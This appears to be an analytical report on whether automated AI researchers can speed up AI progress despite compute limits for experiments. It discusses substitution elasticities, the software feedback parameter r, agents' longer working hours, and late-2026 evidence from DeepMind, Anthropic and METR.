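The researchers disagreed most about whether better thinking could get more out of the same chips. One said that competent people already choose experiments nearly as well as anyone could, because noise in the results limits how much a better choice helps. Another suspected that a few experiments account for most of the value, so a company with abundant labour could pick more of them. Two researchers expected large gains from running experiments at a smaller scale wherever possible.

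Forethought mostly agrees with the optimists. As software improves, each experiment needs less computing power, so the same hardware can run more of them every year. Researchers can also use small runs to predict the results of large ones. OpenAI forecast some of GPT-4's properties from systems trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. AI researchers could catch bugs before a run starts and stop it once the result is clear. They could also shift to work that needs few chips, such as prompting or building the software that surrounds a model.

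Small experiments can mislead. One interviewee noted that some techniques work only with more computing power. For example, training a model on people's ratings of its answers helps large language models but may not have improved the early ones. A company that tested the method only on small models might have dropped it.

Stamina would help achieve some of these savings, since someone has to watch a run to stop it early. But AI companies already keep their chips busy at night, and one interviewee described a backlog of experiments waiting to run. A chemistry laboratory that is empty at weekends has more spare capacity for a tireless researcher to use.

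### Estimates of substitution

Economists have only begun to measure how well labour replaces compute in AI research. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated this in their 2025 paper *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. One version of their model gave an elasticity of substitution of about 2.6, which would make labour a good substitute for compute. Another version, which accounted for the rising cost of experiments near the size of the best models, gave an elasticity of about zero.

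In the example with eight times the labour, one of those two results implies progress nearly four times as fast, and the other implies no change. Data from four companies over ten years isn't enough to tell which version is right, particularly since staff and computing power grew together for most of that time.

Other forecasters choose a formula that seems reasonable. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes a model by Greenblatt in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Eight times the labour with the same compute would then make progress about 3.1 times as fast. The labour exponent of 0.55 is within the range of 0.4 to 0.9 for human researchers' hours, but this is weak support for either, since both rest largely on judgment.

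I lean towards an elasticity somewhat below 1 for AI research over a year or two, because most interviewees named experiments as the constraint and described only partial ways around it. Over longer periods, researchers can change what they work on to suit the resources they have, which should raise the elasticity.

### Whether progress would keep accelerating

Some forecasters worry more about a feedback loop than about a one-time gain in speed. In this loop, automated researchers improve AI software, which lets the same chips run more or better automated researchers. Forethought models this with a quantity *r*, the number of times software doubles in capability or efficiency each time the total research done on it doubles. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

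In a simple model, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, so the same chips can then run two researchers. If the next two doublings take 6 and 18 papers, the first three doublings last 2, 3 and 4.5 months, so progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling. If they instead take 3 and 4.5 papers, each doubling lasts three quarters as long as the previous one. If that pattern continued, all the doublings would be over within eight months, although in reality physical limits would intervene.

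More stamina would speed up both the slowing and the accelerating sequence without turning one into the other. If each researcher wrote four papers a month, successive doublings in the slowing sequence would take about two, three and four and a half weeks. The accelerating sequence would end after two months instead of eight.

Estimates of *r* are also unaffected. They compare how fast software improves with how fast the number of researchers grows, and multiplying every year's headcount by four does not change its growth rate.

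How much research depends on experiments, by contrast, could determine which sequence happens. Researchers at Epoch AI, including Ege Erdil, estimated *r* at about 1.4 for image recognition, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 2.4. Forethought raised its guess for AI software to between 1 and 4, partly because software gains new abilities that efficiency measures don't capture. It then lowered the guess to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had more and more computing power for experiments and might have found much less without it.

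Progress could be fast even if it were slowing. Forethought calculates that if *r* is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, software would improve about 30-fold in a little under a year.

Training adds a further delay, since a large model can take months to train however many researchers there are. Companies could use part of each gain in efficiency to shorten training. If training became 30 times as efficient, for example, they could cut a run to a third of its length and still train the model with ten times as much effective computing. Forethought therefore expects long training runs to delay an explosion in software rather than prevent it.

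### AI companies in late 2026

AI companies now provide some evidence about how much AI labour speeds up research, though evidence from two leading companies conflicts. In October 2026, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on one of its models, reported "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development. It also reported that AI was automating some parts of the work but people remained involved. AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, yet about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026).

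An agent's stamina is also less valuable when the agent depends on people. Suppose an agent needs a decision from an engineer after every two hours of work, and the engineer goes home at five. The agent stops at seven and waits until morning, so it works about ten hours a day instead of 24. The engineer could line up eight tasks before leaving, but then they would have eight results to check the next day.

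By late November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was calling recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He meant AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug their successors. His statement and the safety report's may both be true, since the report concerned the speed of the whole process, and AI could be a major help with many parts of it without making the whole much faster. DeepMind also released newer models after the report. But Kavukcuoglu gave no figure in the published account, and a company can release models more often without improving them faster. The safety report's finding is therefore the better evidence for October, and it's unclear how much changed afterwards.

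Anthropic seems to have sped up more. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data on models, staff and computing power, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI with 80% of the acceleration. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included.

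METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check much of this because, according to the report, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

The result surprised some forecasters. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Mowshowitz also puts Anthropic several months ahead of the timeline in *AI 2027*. Greenblatt probably did not underestimate stamina, because he had already allowed a factor of three for longer hours in his earlier picture of full automation.

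The result also bears on Anthropic's safety policy. The policy sets a threshold that is met when progress reaches twice its fastest earlier sustained rate and AI, rather than extra computing power, is the plausible cause. Anthropic said it might soon reach the threshold, while Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks it already has.

Tadepalli disputes how much of the acceleration comes from AI. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but experiments also use computing power, and companies have a strong incentive to buy more of it when their researchers become more productive. After allowing for this, Tadepalli puts AI's share below half.

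In the formula with exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute, doubling the pace of research would take about 3.5 times the labour if compute for experiments stayed fixed, but only twice the labour if compute also doubled.

METR's estimate would also be evidence about substitution if we could trust the 80%. It implies that AI alone made progress about 1.8 times as fast. That speedup would require about 3.2 times as much labour under the square-root rule, but nine times as much with an elasticity of 0.5. Anthropic's staff still do part of the work, so a ninefold increase seems less likely than a threefold one. Either compute limits progress less than the interviewees thought, or Tadepalli is right that more compute became available.

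Better data may settle how much of the acceleration comes from labour and how much from experiments. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much of the company's research AI performs and how the company divides its computing power. Forecasters most need the second figure to separate the two effects. Whatever the split, the measured acceleration already includes the company's gains from agents working overnight, so multiplying it by a factor for stamina would count those gains twice.

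### Patel and Erdil

*When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report by Toner, Beers and colleagues, describes disagreement about what AI's growing role in research means. Some observers see it as a sign that full automation is on the way, while others see a mundane extension of existing tools.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and the researcher Ege Erdil disagree about how soon AI will automate research. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), Patel wrote that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year he would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away or more, but he changed his mind, largely because AI had advanced so quickly in mathematics. Two weeks later, in a debate that Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gave about a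 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040.

Labour is almost the only input that matters in mathematics, because a mathematician needs little besides time to think and a computer can check the proof. Rapid progress there shows that AI systems are becoming more able, but it is weaker evidence of how fast they could improve AI, which also takes experiments. In an April 2025 interview with Patel, Erdil and his colleague Tamay Besiroglu stressed that computing power had grown alongside past progress, and doubted that research effort alone would be enough. If they are right, a company could have excellent AI researchers for some time before its progress became explosive.

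Patel's and Erdil's forecasts are roughly a decade apart, and stamina can't account for much of that gap. Forethought estimates that AI software becomes twice as efficient about every six months, so the same chips can run twice as many copies. A forecaster who wrongly left out a factor of four for longer hours would therefore expect a given amount of AI labour only about a year too late.

### Forecasts that move and forecasts that don't

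The effect of a factor of four for longer hours depends on what someone is forecasting and how they count labour:

| Forecast | Effect of adding the factor |
|---|---|
| When AI matches the best human researchers | None |
| Labour calculated from tokens or tasks completed per day | None, because the count already includes it |
| Labour calculated by treating each running copy as one 40-hour worker | Four times as much, or the same amount about a year sooner |
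| Pace of progress with eight times the labour, elasticity of 1 | Rises from 2.8 to 5.7 times |
| The same, elasticity of 0.5 | Rises from 1.8 to 1.9 times |
| Whether software progress accelerates or slows down | None, if *r* stays the same |

The factor matters most early on, when a company has few AI workers and plenty of computing power for experiments. If a laboratory with 100 researchers adds 25 copies of a par-human system, its headcount rises by a quarter but its total working hours roughly double. A company with a million copies probably has more labour than its experiments can use, so the copies' longer hours add little.

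Stamina also matters more for deadlines than for total output. If two competing companies have the same chips and pay for the same number of machine hours, the one whose systems can work overnight without human help could finish an indivisible project in a third of the time.
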